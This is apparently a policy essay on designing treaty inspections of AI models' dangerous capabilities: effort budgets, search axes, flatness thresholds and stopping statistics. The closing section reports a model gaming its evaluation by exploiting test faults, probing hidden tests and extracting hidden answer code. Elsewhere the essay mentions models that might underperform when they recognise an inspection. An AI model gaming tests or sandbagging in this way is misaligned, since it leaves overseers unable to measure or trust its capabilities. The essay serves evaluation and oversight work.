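The parties could instead use the developer's own best effort as the standard. The developer usually knows its model better than anyone else, and inspectors who did less than the developer might miss capabilities that the inspected state already knew about. But a developer that tested very little would then face an easy inspection. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight companies had reported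 about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques, but the comparison found none mentioned for the models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Those five companies may have done unpublished work. A treaty would still need records that inspectors could check, and a state could hide its best results. Records of the developer's effort are therefore more useful for raising the inspectors' budget than for setting it. If they show runs of 200 million tokens, the inspectors should be able to use at least as many.

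A flat amount treats every state alike and requires no theory about attackers, but it goes out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter wrote that this figure may have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, and making emergency updates in rare cases.

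Two years may be too long for a token budget. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the length of the task, so if the length of the tasks that models can do doubled every six months, a budget would be 16 times too small after two years. Drafters could build in an automatic increase:

B(t) = B0 × 2^(t/d)

Here B(t) is the budget after t months, B0 is the starting budget, and d is the number of months the budget takes to double. If B0 is 50 million tokens per run and d is 6, inspectors would have 200 million tokens per run after one year and 800 million after two. The inspectorate could re-estimate d each year from tests of public models. States would still argue about the estimate, but they would not have to renegotiate the budget each time.

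A flat amount that rises in this way is probably the easiest for rivals to accept, because neither side has to rely on the other's records or agree on who the attackers are. The parties could still check the amount against an attacker's likely spending. If an ordinary criminal could afford longer runs than the inspectors, the budget would be too small.

### What inspectors would vary, and what they would need to see

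Inspectors would divide the budget among the search axes. This list has eight axes, each with three example settings. The real settings would depend on the capability that the treaty restricts.

| Search axis | Three possible settings | Access inspectors need | What the testing could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Plain instructions, worked examples, an expert's plan | Sending text and reading full replies | The test tasks, if the state can read the traffic |
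| Reasoning effort | Low, medium, high | Control of the model's settings | How the model's speed and cost vary |
| Tools | None, a command line, specialist software | A sealed computer system connected to the model | Which tools make the model more dangerous |
| Scaffold | Simple, the inspectors' best, the developer's own | A place to run their code, and a copy of the developer's | The developer's engineering methods |
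| Run length | 10, 50 or 100 million tokens | Enough chips for long runs | How efficiently the state runs its model |
| Parallel attempts | 1, 10 or 100 | Many copies running at once | The state's spare computing capacity |
| Fine-tuning | None, on public examples, on specialist examples | The means to train a copy of the model | Details of the model's design, and the inspectors' dangerous examples |
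| Searcher | Human experts, an AI agent, both together | Experts on site, or an outside model in the facility | Whatever the experts see, or the outside model itself |

Before testing on any axis, inspectors need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Refusals could keep measured performance low and flat even if the model was very capable. The EU Code calls for access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. American developers frequently provide such versions to the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified settings. Developers have not shown that they would give foreign inspectors the same access.

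Inspectors could vary prompts, reasoning effort and run length over a remote connection. The main secret at risk would then be the inspectors' test tasks, because a state that read them could prepare its next model for the tests. Under the EU Code, developers may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. An AI treaty would need the same rule and a technical way to enforce it.

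Tools and scaffolds require more access, and the gains from them can be very large. Google DeepMind's researchers cite an experiment in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. A success rate can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5 percent or less, so inspectors should not trust a near-zero score from a model that had no tools. The developer's own scaffold may not be the best one, as METR found with OpenAI's, but inspectors who left it out could not answer a rival's claim that it was the best.

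Run length depends partly on the scaffold, because some scaffolds let a model stop early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied AI agents that try to exploit software vulnerabilities. The scaffold, like AISI's, summarised long runs, and a summary could repeat the agent's judgement that some step was impossible. Runs with such judgements tended to achieve less, yet some agents later succeeded at what they had called impossible. The researchers therefore tried a scaffold that labelled these judgements as unproven. Inspectors could do the same, and should not count a run as a full-length attempt if the model gave up early.

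Parallel attempts reveal abilities that a model shows only occasionally. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent with ten attempts and about 63 percent with 100. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends much more caution about ending a test when successes are this rare. But for a fixed amount of chip time, more parallel attempts leave less time for each run. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind reported both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for tests of AI research skills. Both sets total about 32 hours.

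Fine-tuning will probably be the hardest method to negotiate. If inspectors train the model themselves, they may learn how the developer built it, and someone could copy the weights. If the inspected state's engineers do the training, they receive the inspectors' examples of the dangerous task and could do the work badly. The parties could put both the model and the examples inside protected hardware, but Harack warns that this technology may not withstand attacks by a determined great power. Fine-tuning also creates a more dangerous model, so the treaty would have to require the inspectors and the state to confirm that they had deleted it.

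The searcher is the person or AI agent that decides what to try next. Human experts bring knowledge missing from the agent's training, but they may remember secrets after they leave. An agent can try thousands of prompts overnight, and technicians can erase its memory afterwards. Each side would have reason to distrust an agent the other developed. If the inspectorate brought in the rival's best model, the rival would risk exposing it to the inspected state. An openly available model would avoid this risk, though it might be a weaker searcher.

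### Too many combinations to test

Eight axes with three settings each require 24 tests if inspectors vary one axis at a time, or 17 if they count the shared starting set-up only once. Testing every combination would take 6,561 (3^8) tests. If each test consists of five runs on each of 40 networks, at $10 a run, the 24 tests would cost $48,000 and all 6,561 would cost about $13 million. Neither figure includes staff or fine-tuning.

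Testing each change separately takes fewer tests, but it can miss gains that appear only when changes are combined. Imagine that a model breaks into 10 networks at first, 11 with longer runs and 12 with better tools, but 18 with both, because the tools let it check its work and the longer runs give it time to correct mistakes. If the capability limit was 20, inspectors who tested each change separately would report a margin of 8 when the true margin was at most 2.

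One way to look for such combinations without trying them all is a test plan called an orthogonal array, which engineers often use. With eight axes at three settings each, 27 tests can include every pair of settings from different axes three times. This plan takes little more work than changing one axis at a time. It could still miss an improvement that needs three or more particular settings at once, and some of the tests may make little sense in practice.

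Inspectors could also choose the best of three sets of tools, keep those tools while they try three run lengths, and then keep the best length while they change the scaffold. This takes at most 24 tests and would find the 18 in the example. But the result can depend on the order of the search, because a scaffold that looks useless early on might have helped once the model had more time. A sensible treaty could require the 27 planned tests and then let inspectors spend some of the remaining runs on improving the best set-ups.

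### A closed list or some room for the inspectors

If the treaty allows only the methods on its list, the inspected state knows in advance what it will have to open to the inspectors, and other parties can easily check whether the inspectors did everything on the list. But an AI treaty with a list as rigid as the nuclear test ban's might soon require inspectors to ignore a method that criminals were already using.

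The parties could instead keep the list and leave a share of the effort, perhaps a fifth, for the inspectors to use as they think best. With a budget of 4,800 runs, the inspectors would have 960 for methods not on the list. Other states could propose methods too. A rival that complained about an untried method after the inspection would have to explain why it had not suggested that method earlier, although it might have had a military reason to keep it secret.

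The inspected state may fear that inspectors will use this freedom to search for secrets. The treaty could therefore give inspectors no more access for the free share than the listed axes already require. Inspectors could then write a new scaffold, for example, but could not demand the model's training data. They should also record each method before they try it, so that they cannot leave out the ones that failed.

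The free share is useful only if inspectors can follow up on what they find. If the listed methods level off at 11 networks and an unlisted scaffold then reaches 15, the plateau at 11 was false, and the inspectors need more runs to find where the new curve levels off. The treaty should allow a limited extension for these runs. No published experiment shows whether a fifth is the right share. States could test different shares in joint exercises and see how often the inspectors' own choices score higher than the listed methods.

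A list with a free share seems the better choice, because a closed list works well only if negotiators can predict which methods will matter. The inspected state gives up some certainty in return for a result that other governments are more likely to believe. The inspectors' report would have to describe every method they tried, including those that failed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation methods is a claim about one test configuration. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends an independent review of the elicitation report and the records of individual runs.

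### What governments have already accepted

The EU Code contains the most detailed commitments on effort. Developers that sign it agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of under-elicitation. The Code's examples are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to computation, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, so it already covers most of the eight axes. Evaluators must also have enough computation for parallel, repeated and sufficiently long runs, and engineers to fix software faults that might lower scores.

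Developers must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or unless they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. An arms-control inspectorate could not accept the exception for a failed search, because the inspected state would have an incentive not to find anyone.

Most of the Code's standards depend on judgement. It requires "adequate" computation without giving a quantity, and it has no rule that an evaluation is complete when measured performance stops rising. The European Commission can discuss with a company what is adequate, since the company wants to sell in the EU. Rival governments would have no such authority over each other, so a treaty would need to give numbers where the Code uses words like "adequate". The Code also binds only companies that sign it, and the governments of the United States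 and China have not accepted any duty under it.

More governments have taken part in *Best Practice*, voluntary guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Russia are not members. The network advises evaluators to state whether safeguards were switched on and to record each change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results.

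The network advises using separate tasks for choosing a method and for reporting the final score, which would be especially useful to inspectors who try many set-ups. Suppose that 24 set-ups are equally good, and that each has a 25 percent chance of breaking into any one of 40 computer networks. The average score would be 10, but the best of the 24 scores would typically be 15 or 16 by luck. If inspectors reported that best score, they could make a change that had no effect look like a breakthrough. Testing the chosen set-up on new computer networks would usually bring the score back to about 10.

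The network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 percent of tasks to choose the method and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 40 networks as tasks, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score, and each would count for between 8 and 12.5 percentage points. An inspectorate would therefore have to build many more networks or reverse the proportions.

The guidance covers automated tests of language models, mostly with questions or short tasks. It leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although a treaty on network attacks would need those most. It has no plateau rule, and the network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. After the members met in Seoul, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that agentic testing would receive particular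 attention in their next guidance. It also summarised advice from France's testing institute to start with light tests and test more deeply only where the results could change a decision. An inspectorate could follow the same principle by testing models more deeply when their scores are close to the limit.

Network members have also tested models together, and their experience shows why a treaty needs precise methods. In a third joint exercise, teams from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two cybersecurity benchmarks. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time. One model did worse as the teams increased the randomness of its answers, while the other's performance hardly changed. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that faults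 in the test computers occurred on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, which may have lowered their scores.

Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. The participants recommended setting the limit "past the point of diminishing returns", which they would find beforehand by testing a comparable model. This is close to a plateau criterion, but it is advice for planning a test and doesn't determine when an inspection is complete. It also depends on finding a comparable model. AISI later found large gains beyond 2.5 million tokens with stronger models, so inspectors relying on the joint exercise would have set their limit far too low.

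In another part of the exercise, two AI models graded the safety of an agent's behaviour. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. Inspectors from two countries could therefore agree on every search axis and still report different curves because they used different graders. AISI warns that the cybersecurity tests involved few models and had limited statistical power. Its list of participants in the exercise includes neither the United States nor China.

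In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published draft guidance, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run the tests and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff. The international network based its own guidance on the NIST draft, so American practice has already influenced the other nine members, but China is outside that process too.

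NIST has since begun to address how much a model helps the person using it, which matters for any budget based on likely attackers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on this subject for comment on November 24, 2026, with a deadline of February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the US government now uses for advanced AI. CAISI, the testing body within NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

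## Setting the flatness threshold, with a worked example

Two rival states might agree on the effort budget and every search axis and still disagree about whether the resulting curve is flat. To prevent this, a treaty would need a calculation that gives both delegations the same answer from the same test records. They could start with the slope formula that McFadyen and colleagues used to describe their curves, and with their cut-off of 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

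No treaty or inspectorate has adopted such a calculation, so the worked figures here are illustrations. Their design and prices come from AISI's cybersecurity tests, but the results are invented.

### One run can decide whether a curve is flat

AISI gave each model five runs on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, or 355 runs in all, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. A run either captures the flag or fails. The score can therefore rise over the last doubling of the budget only if some run first succeeds between 25 and 50 million tokens. If k is the number of these late successes and n is the number of runs, the slope is:

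g = (100 × k / n) / 0.301

With 355 runs and no late successes, the slope is 0. One late success raises it to 0.94 points per tenfold increase, which is below the cut-off of 1, so the curve still counts as flat. Two raise it to 1.87, and the curve no longer counts as flat. The result therefore depends on one of the 355 runs, which might have gone differently if repeated.

A model with a true slope of 2 points per tenfold increase, twice the permitted rate, would average about two late successes in 355 runs. In about 37 percent of inspections, however, it would pass because it had one or none by chance. A model with a true slope of 0.5, half the permitted rate, would fail about 10 percent of the time. Both delegations would compute the same slope from the same records, but either would have good grounds to demand a repeat if it disliked the result.

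### How many runs the parties would need

The parties could instead require inspectors to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true slope is below the threshold. If each run has a probability p of being a late success, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article on how to interpret a count of zero.

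By this rule, 355 runs with no late successes show only that the true slope is probably below 2.8. To show that it is below 1, inspectors would need about 1,000 runs with no late successes. AISI reported an average cost of $10 a run with its limit of 50 million tokens, so 1,000 runs would cost about $10,000. Harder tasks can cost more. Irregular, the company that worked with AISI, paid an average of up to about $20 a run for most hard challenges and nearly $100 for a few.

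The number of runs falls quickly if the parties accept a steeper slope:

| Flatness threshold (points per tenfold increase) | Gain allowed over the last doubling (points) | Runs needed with no late successes | Cost at $10 a run | Runs needed with one late success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | $10,000 | 1,580 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 500 | $5,000 | 790 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 200 | $2,000 | 315 |
| 8.3 | 2.5 | 120 | $1,200 | 190 |

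A threshold of 8.3 corresponds to one more network out of 40 for a doubling of effort.

The inspected state would have a different objection, that the strict version can fail a model well within its threshold of 1. A model with a true slope of 0.5 would get through 1,000 runs without a late success only about 22 percent of the time. To pass that model 90 percent of the time and still fail a model with a slope of 1 at least 95 percent of the time, inspectors would need about 10,000 runs, at a cost of about $100,000, and would have to allow up to 20 late successes. A threshold of 5 is more practical. With 355 runs and at most one late success allowed, a model with a true slope of 5 would pass about 3 percent of the time, and one with a true slope of 0.5 would pass about 90 percent of the time.

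A thousand runs also take time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about that size, with six runs on each task. The runs should in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because computers fail, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs.

### Why repeated runs of one task count for less

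Inspectors could reach 1,000 runs by giving each of the 71 tasks 14 or 15 runs. If the parties care only about those 71 tasks, every independent run counts in full. But a treaty on network attacks is meant to cover real networks, and the tasks are only a sample of what a model would face there. Repeating the same task 15 times tells inspectors little about how the model would perform on a network they didn't build.

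In METR's tests on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For tasks in the first two groups, runs after the first did not change the measured success rate.

Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n_eff is the number of independent runs that would be about as informative as the actual runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, AISI's 355 runs are as informative as about 118 independent runs. Adding runs to the same 71 tasks could never raise this above 142, because n_eff approaches 71/ρ as m grows. To get the equivalent of 1,000 independent runs at the same ρ and five runs per task, inspectors would need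 3,000 runs on 600 tasks.

The value of 0.5 is invented, and nobody has published one for late successes. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the similarity directly. But the parties could estimate ρ from joint tests of a public model before fixing the number of tasks. They might well find that they could not build enough networks to support a threshold of 1 for network attacks in general. In that case, they could apply the threshold only to the listed tasks and leave a wider gap below the capability limit.

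The treaty must also specify what inspectors count, because two delegations with the same test record could honestly report different failure rates. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The company tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced such a response, but not the share of all 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

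### From a flat curve to a safe distance below the limit

A flat curve at 49 percent should not reassure anyone if the capability limit is 50 percent. The parties also need an estimate of the residual gain from effort beyond the inspection's budget. If the slope stays the same, the residual gain is:

R = g × log10(A / T)

Here A is the effort an attacker could put into an attempt, and T is the effort the inspectors put in. If the attacker has a hundred times the inspectors' budget, log10(100) is 2, so the residual gain is twice the slope. On AISI's tasks, this attacker would spend about $1,000 and use up to 5 billion tokens on each run. A slope of 1 would give the attacker 2 more percentage points. A slope of 8.3 would give about 17 more, which is equivalent to between six and seven of 40 networks.

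Inspectors should use the upper bound on the slope in this formula, because the measured slope may be too low by chance. One late success in 355 runs gives a measured slope of 0.94 but an upper bound of about 4.4. For the attacker with a hundredfold budget, the upper bound gives a residual gain of about 9 points, compared with 2 from the measured slope.

The parties could combine these steps into a single test:

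1. Inspectors complete the agreed number of runs at the full budget and record how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded.
2. They count the late successes and calculate the 95 percent upper bound on the slope, which must be below the flatness threshold.
3. They multiply this bound by log10(A/T) to get the residual gain.
4. They add the measured score, the residual gain and a safety margin. The total must be below the capability limit.

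Suppose the threshold is 5 points, the capability limit is 50 percent, and two models each have one late success in 355 runs. Both curves count as flat because the upper bound of 4.4 points is below the threshold. The first model scores 30 percent and has a residual gain of 9 points. The parties add a margin of another 9 points because a different set of 71 tasks might have been easier for it. The total is 48 percent, which is below the limit, so the model passes. The second model's curve is just as flat, but it scores 35 percent, so its total is 53 percent and it fails.

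Even the first model's result leaves only 2 points for methods that the inspectors never tried, because the 9-point margin covers only chance variation in the choice of tasks. No formula gives the right allowance for untried methods, but the parties could base it on joint exercises, for instance by taking the largest gain that one team has achieved over another team's plateau on the same model.

The flatness threshold limits how much of the final total depends on the residual gain, which is an extrapolation. That extrapolation is least reliable when the curve is climbing fast and the attacker's budget is far beyond the tested range. If drafters dropped the threshold and relied on the total alone, with the same limit and margin, a model that scored 10 percent could pass with a slope of up to about 15 points per tenfold increase.

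The formula fails if the curve later steepens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. If the slope at 2 million tokens were 3, the formula would predict a gain of about 4 points by 50 million, but the real gain would be 25 points. A curve can steepen like this if many tasks need more tokens than the inspectors' budget allows.

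A few much longer runs would provide some protection. For example, inspectors could choose 20 unsolved tasks at random and give each one run of 500 million tokens, at a cost of perhaps $2,000. If the extra tokens raised the success rate on such tasks to 25 percent, the inspectors would see at least one success more than 99 percent of the time, but they could easily miss a rise to 2 percent.

The formula also covers only longer runs. An attacker could use the same money to make many attempts on one target, so inspectors would need a second curve in which a task counts as solved if any of several runs succeeds. The low-budget end of this second curve can mislead too. On the command-line tasks in TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens.

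### Counting discoveries instead of measuring a slope

Inspectors could count the tasks the model solved for the first time in the last part of their effort, say the final fifth, instead of measuring a slope. This works for any kind of effort, including new prompts and fine-tuning, whereas the slope formula needs effort measured on a single scale such as tokens. A delegate without statistical training could also check the count.

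The two measures can give different results. Suppose ten runs succeed late, all on tasks that the model had already solved in other runs. The slope is 9.4, above every threshold in the table, but there are no newly solved tasks. The model has become more reliable without extending its range. If the capability limit is a number of networks, the parties may care more about newly solved tasks, but a more reliable attacker is also more dangerous. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tend to solve more tasks and to solve the same tasks more consistently.

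To exclude lucky successes, the same researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs had solved it. Treaty drafters should be wary of that rule because, if there are only five runs, it has about a 74 percent chance of missing a task that the model solves 20 percent of the time.

Neither measure estimates what remains undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, was designed for that problem. Ecologists use this kind of statistics to estimate how many animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet seen. The probability that the next observation will be of a new species is about:

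U = f1 / n

Here f1 is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. If many species have been seen only once, others have probably not been seen at all.

*STADS* (2018) applies this method to software testing by treating each distinct behaviour of a program as a species. In an AI inspection, each solved task could be a species. If seven tasks had been solved exactly once in 355 runs, the next run would have about a 2 percent chance of solving a new task, and inspectors could expect to need about 51 more runs to see one solved. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to extend such an estimate to a larger number of future tests. These estimates assume that observations are independent draws from the same source, so inspectors would have to pick the task and set-up for each run at random. AISI's design doesn't meet that condition because it uses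 exactly five runs per task.

If the model has solved nothing, f1 is zero and the estimate is zero, which is no help. *STADS* avoids this problem by counting all behaviours, including harmless ones. An error that testers have not yet seen must be part of some behaviour they have not yet seen, so the chance of a new error is at most the chance of a new behaviour. Inspectors could similarly classify every route that a model tries when it attacks a network. If run after run repeated familiar routes, they would have some evidence that the next run would not succeed by a new one. But rival states would have to agree on when two routes count as different.

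The estimate is also imprecise when samples are small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a general guarantee on the size of its error:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

Here γ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 355 runs and γ at 5 percent, the error could be as large as 27 percentage points. To guarantee an error below 0.3 points, inspectors would need about 2.8 million runs, or $28 million at $10 each. The guarantee is deliberately pessimistic, and the actual error would usually be much smaller. Running millions of inputs is cheap in software testing but not in AI inspections. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), about a method of sorting data into groups, warns that a stopping rule based only on this estimator may stop too early when there are few samples. Inspectors should therefore continue if the estimate is high,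 but they should not end an inspection because of a low estimate from a few hundred runs.

Cost per success, which Irregular proposes tracking, could also be mistaken for a sign of a plateau. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, and it tends to fall as the budget per run grows and then rise again. Suppose 100 runs at $5 each produce 20 successes, and doubling the budget to $10 each produces 25. The cost per success rises from $25 to $40, but the score is still climbing at a rate of 17 points per tenfold increase in budget. An economical attacker might stop where the cost per success is lowest, but a government that wanted one particular target would keep going.

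### A precise score can still be too low

AISI has published a tool, optstop, that drafters might mistake for a ready-made completion criterion. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that optstop ends an evaluation when further repetition would hardly change the estimated score. The tool tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score given the data and the tool's statistical assumptions.

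The tool stops when the interval is narrow enough, for instance 5 percentage points wide (the precision rule), or when the interval has almost stopped narrowing (the stabilisation rule). It applies both rules to the repeated runs of each task and to whole groups of tasks. If neither rule is met, the evaluation uses its full planned budget.

*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports tests in nine settings, most of them with 200 tasks and ten runs of each. The tool would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores it would have reported differed from the full results by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The savings would be smaller in an evaluation that planned fewer runs.

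A tool like this is most likely to stop too soon when successes are rare, because a short series of failures looks very consistent. So when the estimated success rate falls below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this safeguard, so the paper tested it separately on artificial data. In one case, where the true success rate was 0.65 percent, the tool stopped after 120 runs without the safeguard and estimated 2.7 percent. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8 percent.

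The tool still can't show that inspectors have tried every way of improving a model's performance. Its stabilisation rule measures the slope of the interval's width, whereas a plateau rule measures the slope of performance against effort, so more runs of a poor set-up produce a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

The paper tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same writing tasks with limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens per answer. The tool stopped early at every limit and closely reproduced the full result. But the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.6 higher with 5,000 tokens than with 50. An inspector who had used only the 50-token limit would have had a stable, precise score far below what the model scored with longer answers.

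An inspectorate could still use optstop to save money on set-ups it has already measured well and spend the savings on untried ones. The tool records the reason for each decision to stop, which a rival state could check. But its usual target, an interval 5 points wide, is too coarse for the slope test because it cannot show whether a score rose by 0.3 points over the last doubling. The parties would have to set a much stricter target or not let the tool control the runs for the slope test.

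### How much a clean result can change anyone's mind

Statistics can also show how far an inspection that finds nothing should shift a suspicious government's opinion. Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. For n independent trials that all come out clean, the factor is:

Λ = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

p1 is the chance that a trial exposes the problem if the model is dangerous, and p0 is the chance if the model is acceptable. In the slope illustration, suppose "dangerous" means a slope of 1 and "acceptable" means a slope of 0.5. After 1,000 runs without a late success, Λ is about 0.22. A government that initially thought the two slopes equally likely would now put the chance of the steeper one at about 18 percent. A government that was initially 90 percent sure of the steeper slope would still be 67 percent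 sure.

Kaur argues more broadly that clean results are good evidence about common problems and poor evidence about rare ones. She compares a given rate of harmful outputs with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 percent, 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If it is 1 in 10,000, the same shift takes about 46,000 trials. With a maximum of 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such rare problems, she recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

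Skilled testers can do much better than this, because they are more likely to expose a problem if it exists. Suppose a team would find a dangerous capability 90 percent of the time if the model had it, and would wrongly report it 10 percent of the time if the model did not. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model lacks the capability rise ninefold. If the team's false-report rate were 85 percent instead, even five campaigns that found nothing would raise those odds less than ninefold.

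Kaur insists that a campaign in which each step depends on the previous one is a single trial, however many prompts it includes. For a second trial, a new team has to start from the beginning without seeing the first team's work. So a thousand runs by one team with one scaffold can measure that scaffold's slope precisely, but they are only one attempt to find the best method. Once the slope is clear, a second independent team would probably be more useful than another thousand runs.

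To use these formulas, the inspectorate would have to measure how often its teams succeed on a model known to have the capability. It would get this figure from the exercises with deliberately hidden skills that states could hold before a treaty. As Kaur acknowledges, the figure would overstate the teams' success rate on a model that recognises an inspection and underperforms.

The amount of evidence required depends on values as well as statistics. In Kaur's decision rule, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of C × O, where C is how many times worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to delay unnecessarily, and O is the odds of danger before the test. If the inspected state considers danger and safety equally likely and a mistaken clearance ten times as bad as a delay, it needs a tenfold shift. A rival that puts the odds of danger at nine to one and considers the mistake 100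 times as bad needs a 900-fold shift. If the dangerous rate were 1 percent, these shifts would require about 460 and 1,350 clean trials. The negotiators would have to bargain over a number between the two, because no experiment could determine whose values and starting odds to use.

### Looking at the results more than once

A confidence level of 95 percent applies to a test that inspectors plan in advance and perform once. If they check repeatedly and stop the first time the curve passes, the model has several chances to pass by luck. Suppose the plan is to pass a model after 1,000 runs with no late successes. One occurs, so the inspectors add 580 runs to reach the 1,580 that the table requires for one late success. Although each threshold is correct for a single test, using both in sequence raises the chance of passing a model with a true slope of 1 from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.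 If the inspectors may extend the test again after a second late success, the chance rises to about 9 percent.

If the model were tested in five separate batches of 1,000 runs and passed if any batch was clean, its chance of passing would be about 23 percent. Every repeat would benefit the inspected state, so its rival would have good reason to object.

The simplest remedy is to set the number of checks in the treaty and make each one stricter. If inspectors may check five separate batches, each check could allow a 1 percent chance of error instead of 5 percent. A clean batch would then need about 1,530 runs instead of 1,000. The same correction should apply if inspectors raise the token limit in stages and plan to stop at the first doubling that looks flat.

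Newer statistical methods let testers check results as often as they like. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimate of unseen failures that remains valid at every check, unlike the standard Good-Turing estimate, which assumes a fixed sample. It also derives limits on how long testing must continue. An inspectorate that expects to add runs as it learns could use such a method, although delegates would find it harder to check than a count of late successes.

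*Knowing When to Stop* argues instead that Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever rule ended the data collection, because they depend only on the data and a prior (the analyst's assumptions beforehand). Rival states would not share a prior, so the treaty would have to specify one. Bayesian intervals can also be too narrow in practice. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time.

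### Deciding what counts as a success

All of these calculations start from a list of successes and failures, and the parties may disagree about the list. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In some cases it submitted code designed to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

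The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A suspicious rival would be unlikely to accept scores supplied by the developer.

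The slope test is just as sensitive. If reviewers suspect cheating in two late successes among 355 runs, the slope is 1.87 when those successes count and 0 when they don't. Under a threshold of 1, the reviewers' decision about those two runs would determine whether the curve was flat.

METR's usual rule may also be wrong for a treaty on network attacks. A model that breaks into the computer that grades it has not done the assigned task, but it has shown a skill the treaty is meant to limit. Inspectors should report the break-in as a separate finding, fix the fault and run the task again. If they cannot fix it in time, they could calculate the slope and the final total with and without the disputed runs, and treat the curve as flat only if it passes both ways.

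The reviewers should not know how many tokens a run had used when it succeeded, because that would let them work out which decisions would change the slope. METR already has several people check runs that software or staff have flagged. A treaty could require reviewers from both sides to classify the flagged runs before anyone calculates the curve.

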